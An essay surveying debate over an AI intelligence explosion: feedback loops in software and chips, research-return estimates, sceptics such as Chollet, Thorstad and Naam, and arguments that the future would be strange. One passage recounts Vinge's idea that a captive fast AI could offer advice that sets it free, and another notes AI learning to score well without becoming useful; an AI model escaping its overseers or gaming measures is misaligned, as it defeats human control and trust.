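AI could improve AI through three feedback loops, in which it improves its software, designs better chips, or works with robots to build more chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate the delay in each loop and the chance that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work.

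| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

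These percentages are very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and anything else that people might do to slow AI down.

The loops further down the table are slower but more likely to accelerate. Robots that can build everything a robot needs can double their own number, and then build new robots twice as fast. Any improvement in their design takes r above 1. For chips, Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. After several adjustments, they put the current r for research labour alone at around 4. For software, they use an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and the economist Tom Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

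Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can train AI on recordings of their own staff doing it. By contrast, much of the knowledge in chip design passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and researchers have to test new ideas on physical equipment. Chip production also requires capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. Companies benefit sooner from automating software, which gives them a further reason to do it first.

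The order also affects who would be in charge. Whoever owned the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely a company in the United States, would control a software explosion. An explosion that needed better chips would also depend on firms in places such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed many more factories could favour countries that build quickly, including China.

If software alone is too weak to cause an explosion, the other two loops could still cause one later. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates gradually as robots build more factories. In another, software improves about a thousandfold within months and then stalls until chips catch up.

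### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues concede that four things hinder the software loop: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work that takes a fixed amount of time. They think the loop could overcome all four, but the evidence is uneven.

The most evidence is available on diminishing returns, because r measures them directly. Central estimates of r are above 1, but their ranges mostly extend below it. The data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, which probably made software progress look easier than it would be on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson suggest one reason is that each increase in compute may have made new easy discoveries possible, such as algorithms that only work in very large models, and that this supply would stop without new chips.

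Limited compute could also stop AI researchers from testing their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion from software alone looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Millions of AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. Data may be less of a problem, since work in AI research is quick to check.

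The evidence on tasks that are hard to automate is thinner. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation can produce an explosion even when some tasks slow progress. But the result assumes that AI automates research on both software and hardware, so it gives only indirect support to the case for software alone. They also say there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult for AI.

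The last friction is the clearest problem for the 17-month example. From the third doubling onwards, each doubling takes less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Companies could meet that schedule only if most of the gains came from improving existing models, or if training became much faster. Eth and Davidson show how training might speed up. If it becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can use part of the gain to finish three times sooner and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would make each training run shorter than the last, but would leave less of each efficiency gain for making the model more capable.

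## The case against an explosion

Sceptics make three different claims, and an argument for one may not support the others. Some think the feedback loop will not accelerate, because each improvement in AI does too little to bring about the next. Others accept that it might accelerate for a while but think the acceleration will not last. Still others think society would change slowly even if AI improved very fast.

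Few sceptics deny that AI is helping to improve AI. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that every claim made by believers in an explosion combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale, and the dispute is mostly about speed and scale. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but doesn't think it will lead to a fast takeoff.

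### Intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* is one of the best-known cases against an explosion. In the summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Most human intelligence lies outside any single head, in what civilization has accumulated. Chollet therefore objects to the idea that intelligence is a quantity inside a brain, which a machine could increase by redesigning itself. He thinks that people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do. If so, a better brain would achieve little by itself, and an AI would have to improve the civilization around it, which takes much longer than rewriting a program.

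Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that the civilization of 2017 would have looked like magic to the people of 1517.

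The better example is a chimpanzee raised in a human home, which has much the same surroundings as a child and still doesn't learn to do science. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people in 2017, so the difference between those two years came from culture, as Chollet would expect.

Language models weaken Chollet's argument in another way. Developers train them on a large share of what civilization has written down and give them software tools. An AI that does research therefore starts with much of the culture that Chollet says a mind needs, although it still depends on the outside world for anything nobody has written down or measured.

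Chollet also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no search algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specialized. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this argument. He called the theorem trivial because it concerns random problems, on which nothing can beat trying every answer in turn. Real problems have patterns, and a system that is good at finding patterns can be good at many of them.

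The writer Kevin Kelly makes a more modest version of the point in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium). A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call squirrels smarter than people. Kelly thinks minds differ in kind and every design involves trade-offs, so no machine will beat people at everything. He expects many new kinds of mind to appear, more like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period than a nuclear explosion.

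The AI of 2026 partly fits this description. Patel says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. He adds that it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. Nearly all of an AI's abilities can improve while remaining uneven, and as Chalmers pointed out, the feedback loop doesn't depend on all of them.

### Science as a test case

Chollet's other main argument is that self-improving systems already exist, so we can judge what to expect from their record. His best example is science, which produces better instruments, computers and methods that scientists use to do more science. The number of scientists has also grown enormously, yet Chollet thinks science has advanced at a roughly steady pace. The founders of a field make the easiest discoveries, later researchers need longer training to reach the frontier, and larger fields are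 harder to coordinate. Mind Matters (2018) reported that he expects intelligence to keep rising with civilization and AI, but only linearly.

Whether progress looks steady depends on the measure. Chollet wrote that computers had become only incrementally more useful since 1992, although their performance had grown exponentially. The measure that matters for a feedback loop is the quantity that feeds back into it. In AI research that is software efficiency, which has grown exponentially by Chan and colleagues' figures.

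The loop in science is also weak because a discovery in physics doesn't make physicists smarter or produce more of them within a month. An improvement in AI could do both for AI researchers. Steady progress in science therefore doesn't rule out a much stronger loop in AI.

Chollet's observation still matters because the effort behind AI software has been growing exponentially too. If exponential progress requires exponential growth in staff and computing power, an automated loop would have to supply that growth itself. Whether it could do so depends on r, the returns to research, and existing estimates don't settle its value.

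### Growth that has to last

Even a loop that begins to accelerate might soon slow down. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad challenges the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported, and that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to overcome the reasons for doubting it.

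Those reasons include the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks where one slow step holds up everything else, and physical limits. Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. He argues that the burden of proof falls on people who predict an explosion, though none of this proves that one is impossible. Becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent takes a long run of large gains, so they need evidence that covers the whole run.

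The older arguments do not meet that standard. Chalmers's example of Turing concerns a single invention, and Bostrom's example of an AI reading the internet describes a boost that could happen only once.

AI progress can accelerate for a while and then slow down. Suppose AI software takes six months to double in quality, and the next five doublings take 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 0% less time than the one before. These six doublings take about 26 months, compared with 36 at the original pace, and leave the software 64 times better. If the pattern continues, the seventh doubling takes 5% longer than the sixth, and the eighth takes 10% longer than the seventh. Someone who measured only the first few doublings could easily mistake them for the start of an intelligence explosion.

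*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains an exact condition for acceleration that sustains itself. The condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Algorithms affect their own further progress in two ways. They do so directly, for example by leaving fewer easy improvements to find, and they do so by making AI more capable, which helps with the research. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so acceleration sustains itself when:

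(direct effect of algorithms on their own progress) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on algorithmic progress) > 1

In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, where the AI workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, the direct effect is −0.01 and the effect through AI's own work is 1.40. The total is 1.39, and progress accelerates because this is above 1. Thorstad challenges proponents of an explosion to show that the total would stay above 1 as AI moved far beyond anything in the data, and it might not. If there is a hard ceiling on what models can do, algorithms could keep getting more efficient at an accelerating rate while capability stopped accelerating, which would make AI much cheaper but not much more capable.

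Defenders can now give a better answer than Chalmers or Bostrom could, because they estimate the returns to research from decades of data on software, the kind of support Thorstad found missing. But those data come from AI below the level in question, so they are weak evidence of how long the returns would hold up. A more effective reply is that an explosion doesn't need endless acceleration. In the example above, growth eventually slows, yet the software still improves 64-fold in just over two years. Thorstad's argument is strong against predictions of godlike machines but much weaker against predictions of a few years of very fast progress.

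### A society of minds

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, from a Google research team, expect an intelligence explosion but dispute that it will happen inside one machine. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), they call the picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together, without any upgrade to the individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let people build on what others had worked out. Writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, and the accounting system was in effect more intelligent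 than he was.

Evans and colleagues find the same pattern inside today's AI. In an earlier study they describe, the written reasoning of the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contained something like a debate, in which different points of view were questioned, checked against one another and reconciled. Longer thinking alone did not account for the models' better answers. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems changed with it, which suggests that the debate was one cause of the improvement. Nobody had trained the models to debate this way, and the behavior also emerged when developers rewarded a model only for correct answers.

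Evans and colleagues extend this to whole populations. An AI agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results, and any copy that got stuck could do the same. People would be part of the system too, with one person directing many agents or many people sharing one. They imagine eight billion humans interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and later trillions, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

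| | A single self-improving machine | The society that Evans and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | One system's own intelligence | The way many people and AI agents work together |
| How it improves | The system redesigns itself or builds its successor | Agents divide tasks, disagree and combine results within better institutions |
| Where people are | Left behind | Inside the system, in changing roles |
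| How people keep control | Give the machine the right goals | Assign roles to agents and have them check one another, as courts and auditors do |

The table's last row shows the main practical difference. Evans and colleagues think that correcting an AI through human feedback, as a parent corrects a child, can't work for billions of agents. They would rather build institutions that depend more on roles than on who fills them, as a courtroom works with any competent judge. They also worry that policies against a single superintelligence target something that may never exist.

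However, this is a weaker argument against the feedback loop than it seems. The Forethought researchers, like Chan and colleagues, already assume a workforce of millions, so a society of agents could run the loop as well as one machine could. Evans and colleagues accept that intelligence will become radically more powerful, but reject a common belief about what an explosion would look like. They also give no growth rate, so their explosion could be fast or slow.

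In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) argues that running more agents in parallel mostly helps a group solve problems sooner. Its ability to solve harder problems improves less and less as agents join, and may stop improving altogether. He finds that models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains from adding agents than experiments have shown. Evans and colleagues could reply that the groups in those experiments were badly organized, since hardly anyone has applied a century of research on human teams to AI. Naam agrees that better ways of dividing the work could change the result, and that there is less experimental data than he would like.

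### Naam's calculation

Naam is usually optimistic about technology, and he expects AI to progress much faster than almost any other field. In his September 2026 essay, he considers whether even a fully automated loop would be strong enough to produce runaway improvement. Much of his evidence comes from inside OpenAI, as reported in the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared three weeks earlier.

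OpenAI's figures show its research staff adopting AI agents very quickly. In January, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used them daily, and that use would have cost a customer more than $600 a day. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

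Naam first argues that the agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. An outside test supports this point. Buntz (2026) reports in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that researchers from Princeton and six other institutions found that agents failed when the research task was open-ended.

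Naam's second point is that the extra activity brings little useful work. By his count, OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the elasticity of experiments with respect to tokens is constant, it is about 0.1, so doubling the tokens adds only about 7% to the number of experiments.

That number is a rough guide at best. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. But counting experiments doesn't measure any improvement in their quality, and researchers also used agents to write code, monitor training runs and get technical help. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time.

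Naam's third point is that keeping up the current pace of progress takes ever more resources. Training a model for longer or letting it think for longer brings steeply diminishing returns. He adds that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with helping to maintain the pace. If so, some of AI's help already goes into offsetting the growing difficulty of the work, leaving less to speed up progress.

These points lead to Naam's main estimate, that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the required strength is 1, the present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. A few moderate losses are enough to make it that low, because the strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its steps. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithms makes AI 0.4% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithm research by 0.4%. The strength of the loop is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.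 This example isn't Naam's, but it shows why he says that diminishing returns at every step matter so much. He thinks that full automation wouldn't remove them, and that a self-sustaining loop would probably require repeated conceptual breakthroughs.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared forecasts of AI's time horizon with new data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Based on a general index of AI capability, the best models at the start of September should have had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimates from the real work were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which means the forecast was 133 times the first and 177 times the second. Part of the gap may arise because test designers choose tasks that somebody can complete and a program can mark, while a real request may be vague or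 impossible. Critics raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, and also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies.

METR's assessment of Anthropic estimated that the company's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. This challenges Naam's claim, as summarized by Smith, that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. Naam had made the claim in a September essay, about six weeks before METR published its assessment. He objects that outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic made METR remove its most compelling evidence. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) also points out the redactions, and adds that the company was about to sell shares to the public.

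Even if METR is right, the loop could be as weak as Naam thinks, because a loop too weak to cause an explosion can still double the speed of research. A speed-up that kept growing as AI improved, without a matching rise in spending on chips and staff, would be strong evidence against his estimate.

The best reply to Naam is that he measured the loop too early. Patel compares AI research to mathematics. He recalls, in a passage that Smith quotes, that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He expects the same sudden jump in AI research because it too has results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Once AI matches the best human researchers, it could also work around the clock at about ten times human speed. If that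 happened, figures from a period when people still had to step in would understate the loop's strength.

One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that the hard part is choosing what to measure, since an AI can learn to score well without becoming more useful. Patel answers that past breakthroughs spread well beyond the tasks researchers first tested them on. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. He also cites a study he did with a Princeton student, which found that better training data explained more of the progress in models' initial training from 2019 to 2026 than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and artificial examples, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

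This makes a sudden jump in AI's research ability more plausible, but it doesn't show that each later improvement would make the next one easier, which is what Naam doubts. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, says he "could well be next", and asks for better data.

### Invention is faster than adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mainly on what happens outside the laboratory. They argue that AI will transform the economy as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" because they expect these effects to arrive gradually, through institutions that people control, and expect AI to remain a tool rather than become a runaway superintelligence.

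They separate three processes that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. Narayanan's slides use programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor that uses it is the product. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and goes further when people adapt to what the product makes possible, perhaps with software tailored to each user.

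Each process has its own pace, and speeding one up doesn't necessarily speed up the others. A model can pass a professional exam long before anyone has a product that a professional can rely on. Organizations then have to change how they work, which can also be slow. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. In work where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor find that adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, partly because regulators and institutions limit its speed. They have kept this view as AI has improved. They are expanding the essay into a book, and Kapoor was due to present its argument again in January at Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026).

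Experience so far gives them some support. On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith writes that artificial general intelligence, or whatever one wants to call it, "is certainly here", yet the world remains much the same apart from a boom in building data centres. Kelly gives another reason for delay. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading all the published research, because the results conflict and resolving the conflicts takes more experiments on living things.

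*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it denies that a gradual start makes AI a normal technology, because effects that arrive slowly at first can still end up changing what it means to be human more than any earlier invention did. Electricity is also an imperfect guide to AI, because it never helped to design its own replacement.

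Slow adoption in the wider economy also does little to slow the feedback loop. AI companies are probably the easiest places to use AI. Their staff understand the tools, can change them when they fail and need no regulator's permission to use them for writing code. At OpenAI, the median researcher went from modest to daily use of agents in under eight months. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly, and AI research could still accelerate. Institutions that were slow to adopt one generation of AI would then face a much more capable one.

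## The case that the world would be stranger than forecast

The strangeness claim contradicts forecasts such as Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes a gradual future. In that future, regulators and courts can more or less keep up with technology, people still make the decisions that matter, and AI is still a tool with no interests of its own. Economists also tend to forecast growth within familiar bounds. Bryan Caplan, for example, writes in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI.

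The world could turn out stranger than forecast in how fast it changes, what it contains or who controls it. The pace would be strange if familiar kinds of change, such as new weapons and new medicines, came too fast for people to adjust. The content would be strange if it included things with no counterpart today, such as a worker who makes a hundred copies of herself in a morning. Control would be strange if AI systems, or a handful of people who owned them, made the decisions that voters, judges and managers make now. A world can be strange in one of these ways and ordinary in the others. For example, if companies handed their management over to AI across fifty years, control would become very strange even though the change was gradual.

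### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse base their argument on the pace of change. They ask the reader to imagine that everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925.

| Event | Actual date | Compressed date |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | 1931 | Late 1925 |
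| Discovery of nuclear fission | 1938 | Mid-1926 |
| First test of an atomic bomb | 1945 | Early 1927 |
| Cuban missile crisis | 1962 | Late 1928 |
| First people on the moon | 1969 | Mid-1929 |

In this version the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with a 24-hour deadline they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

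If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would go just as before and nobody would notice. The argument therefore depends on what does not speed up. People can't think, talk or learn ten times faster, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

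They think something like this is likely because AI's capacity for research is growing so fast. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that AI's efficiency grows about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers a given level of technology can support grows about 25-fold. Suppose AI does 1 unit of research to humanity's 100. If AI research grows 25-fold a year and human research grows by 4%, the total goes from 101 to 129 after one year and to 733 after two. AI adds little to the total until it roughly matches human research, and soon after that it does most of the research.

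The trends may well slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as electricity supply. But if AI's research effort grew only fivefold a year, the total in this example would still pass 700 after four years. The argument's weaker step is from research effort to discovery, since seven times as much effort may not produce seven times as many discoveries.

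MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, and expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than drug development and particle physics. This makes a full century of progress in every field less likely, but the unevenness would itself be strange. For example, scientists could have thousands of promising drug designs but be able to test only a few.

### Minds smarter than the forecaster

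Vinge expected a future that people could not understand even with time, unlike a faster twentieth century. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge had noticed the problem among his fellow science-fiction writers. They used to set the unimaginable parts of their stories millions of years ahead, but by 1993 those who extrapolated carefully were running into what he called an opaque wall much closer to the present.

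Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can test plans in their heads and discard those that fail, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that could run such simulations much faster would be as different from people as people are from other animals.

Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are like human minds but faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which are also better. If a captive AI of the weak kind thought a million times as fast as its guards, one week for them would be about 19,000 years for it. Vinge had little doubt that it could come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. But he doubted that a dog's mind, even run at high speed for a thousand subjective years, would arrive at a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge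 parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. He thought that even ideas of good and evil would need rethinking, because people developed them for separate minds that communicate slowly.

Some predictions, including Vinge's own, are still possible, and Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains why. A weak chess player can't predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and would guess the same move for him as for an ordinary grandmaster. But the weak player can predict that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster, and a draw or a loss would prove that prediction wrong. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn a friend will take on the drive to the airport, but can predict that they will get there.

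Both predictions depend on knowing that Kasparov wants to win and the friend wants to catch the flight. People who knew what a superintelligence wanted could predict that it would probably succeed, by means they had not thought of. Without that knowledge, they could predict only that the world would change to suit somebody or something. The chess example is therefore a good argument that the AI's methods would be strange, but whether the results would be strange too depends on whose goals it pursued.

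Chess also makes superior intelligence look more decisive than it often is, because nothing on the board is hidden and the better player usually wins. Luck and missing information matter more in a war or a market.

The programmer Hal Finney suggested that people might work out a few broad facts about superintelligent beings, perhaps by reasoning about selection and evolution. He was writing in a debate that Hanson led on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, preserved as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He was answering the common claim that humans could no more understand a superintelligence than an insect can understand humans. Finney replied that insects do quite well, and he thought that even very simple minds can get the important things right. A butterfly avoids all large animals, including people, which is sensible because some of them are trying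 to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have thrived on human company.

### Minds that can be copied

Hanson later attempted this kind of reasoning at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer, creating an emulation, or em, with the memories and habits of the person scanned. In his scenario, nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so ems remain psychologically human. He then uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would happen if workers were software.

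One consequence is very low pay. When a job pays more than an em costs to run, it is worth copying an em to fill it, so pay falls to about the cost of the hardware. This argument, which Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. Hanson estimates that scans of 1,000 people, plus 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring nearly all wages within about four times the cost of the hardware, so if the hardware cost $2 an hour, few ems would earn more than about $8.

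An em with five reports to write could make five copies in the morning, each of which writes one report and then ends. Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs and expects them to do most of the work. He thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon, not as death. In his scenario, all the copies of one original person form a clan, whose members trust each other more than family members do. Clans borrow money, accept legal liability and take part in politics as units. The 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages.

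The typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences almost three years in a day. Physical distance matters far more at this speed. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to the em. Beyond that distance, conversations in virtual reality start to lag, so ems crowd into a few dense, hot cities.

Law and politics have to change too. Hanson finds that one vote per em works badly, presumably because anybody with enough hardware could create voters, and that weighting votes by speed might work better. Police could have a spur search someone's private records and report only the crimes it found. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the em economy doubles every month or faster, compared with about every 15 years for the human economy. Hanson guesses that the whole era might last only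 a year or two, which the typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

None of this requires superintelligence. Ems marry, practise religion, compete for status and flatter their bosses. Hanson changes only how people can be copied and how fast they run, and wages, cities, voting, policing and death change as a result. The book is therefore a useful test of the mainstream picture, in which AI improves greatly and the institutions around it stay roughly as they are.

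*The Age of Em* is a poor guide to what will happen next. AI already writes most of the code at a leading laboratory, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulated brains, or "ems", arrived. His reasoning about copies still applies fairly well, because a company can already run many identical copies of an AI agent and delete them when they finish. The parts that depend on human motives are much less applicable, since an AI agent may have no wish to vote, marry or retire.

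Several critics find Hanson's world too tame. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) calls his book too conservative to cover later periods, when more unusual minds might dominate. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expects owners to alter ems until they are "effectively inhuman", parts in an economy that runs for its own sake. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander seems unable to see people who concentrate on their work as human. A reviewer for Washington Monthly also expects a weird future, but thinks Hanson's method should generate complexity rather than break it down.

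Caplan, by contrast, finds the book too wild. He objects to Hanson's fairly peaceful scenario, arguing that even a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation adds up to a very high risk in each human generation. At 1,000 times human speed, a 25-year generation takes about nine days, so a 1% risk of war per generation would add up to a risk of about one in three over a calendar year. His objection also suggests that a fast society would be less stable than people would expect from their experience of slow ones.

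### Why people expect too little change

In *Stranger Than History* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that people systematically underestimate how odd the future will be. He asked readers to imagine living in 1901 and choosing between bizarre statements about the future and statements that later turned out to be true. One of the true statements was that nothing in the universe can go faster than a certain speed. A sensible person in 1901 would have had little reason to find the true statements less crazy.

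Six days later, in *Why is the Future So Absurd?* (2007), he suggested some psychological causes, including hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias*, by Yudkowsky, Nesov and colleagues, describes experiments in which people who knew that an event had happened judged it much more predictable than those who didn't know. Warning them about the bias made little or no difference. The past therefore looks less surprising than it was, and people expect the future to be unsurprising too.

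Another cause is that history seems to move from the absurd to the normal. Most people used to be peasants and women could not vote, and neither is true in rich countries now, so it is easy to conclude that the world becomes steadily less absurd. Yudkowsky recommends imagining the changes in reverse. You would find it extremely strange if your electrical appliances vanished and you woke up as a peasant farmer. The future could feel at least as strange, even if it were better.

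He also suspects that people imagine one change at a time, and none bigger than the biggest they remember. People who live on flood plains make a similar mistake when they treat the worst flood so far as the worst possible. But many changes happen together. Suppose twenty developments each have a 10% chance of happening by 2050, independently of each other. A forecaster who rules out all twenty will, on average, be right on eighteen of them. But there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen and make the forecaster's picture of 2050 wrong. If the developments share a cause, such as an intelligence explosion, they are more likely to happen together or not at all.

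A related mistake is to change one thing and hold everything else fixed. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* calls the result an incongruent forecast. In one example, hospitals are full of people dying of Covid and everyone knows somebody who has it, but restaurants are as busy as ever. In another, AI becomes as capable as ChatGPT and nobody outside the field notices. A forecast in which AI does most office work by 2035, while income tax, university degrees and office rents stay the same, would also be incongruent.

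This is good advice, but it doesn't always make a forecast stranger. In the Covid case, people stayed at home even in places without lockdowns, so countries with different policies ended up more alike than the post's author had expected. People will also react to AI. They may ban things, strike, or refuse to buy from companies without human staff, and some of these reactions would keep the world more familiar.

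Psychological biases can explain why people would fail to see a strange future coming, but people would have the same biases if the future were going to be dull. To show that the future will be strange, Yudkowsky also needs the arguments about speed, intelligence and copying.

### The record of past futurists

A reader commenting on *Stranger Than History* pointed out an obvious flaw in the comparison with 1901. Yudkowsky had picked out absurd-sounding statements that came true. Someone who believed the most absurd predictions that people actually made in 1901 would have been wrong nearly every time.

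Another reader listed facts about 2007 that would once have amazed him, including that nobody had been to the moon since 1972 and that the world still ran largely on fossil fuels. Futurists had expected much more change in space travel and energy. Forecasts about AI also have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away and found evidence for it. They also found that no group of predictors stood out, including experts. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right.

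These failures are good reasons to distrust confident dates and detailed pictures of the future, including Hanson's. They are weaker evidence against the strangeness claim, which concerns what would happen after an intelligence explosion. Earlier futurists' predictions about the effects of machines that could outthink people were never tested, because no such machines existed.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar reply in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*. It grants that the rule "nothing ever happens" works very well most of the time. Someone who applied it every year for the past thousand years would have been right almost every time but missed the Industrial Revolution. Someone who expected a revolution every year would have done far worse. Expecting an exception therefore requires a specific reason, and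 Yudkowsky and Soares offer two: machines may come to make discoveries far faster than people, and they may have goals of their own. AI research in 2026 provides some evidence for the first, though how far it extends to other sciences is uncertain. The second is more disputed, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the future it implies.

### What would stay the same

People would still want food, company and the respect of their neighbours after an intelligence explosion. Hanson agrees, and expects the lives of ordinary humans to change fairly little in the age of em. In his scenario, they own much of the wealth and live comfortably at the edge of a society they no longer run.

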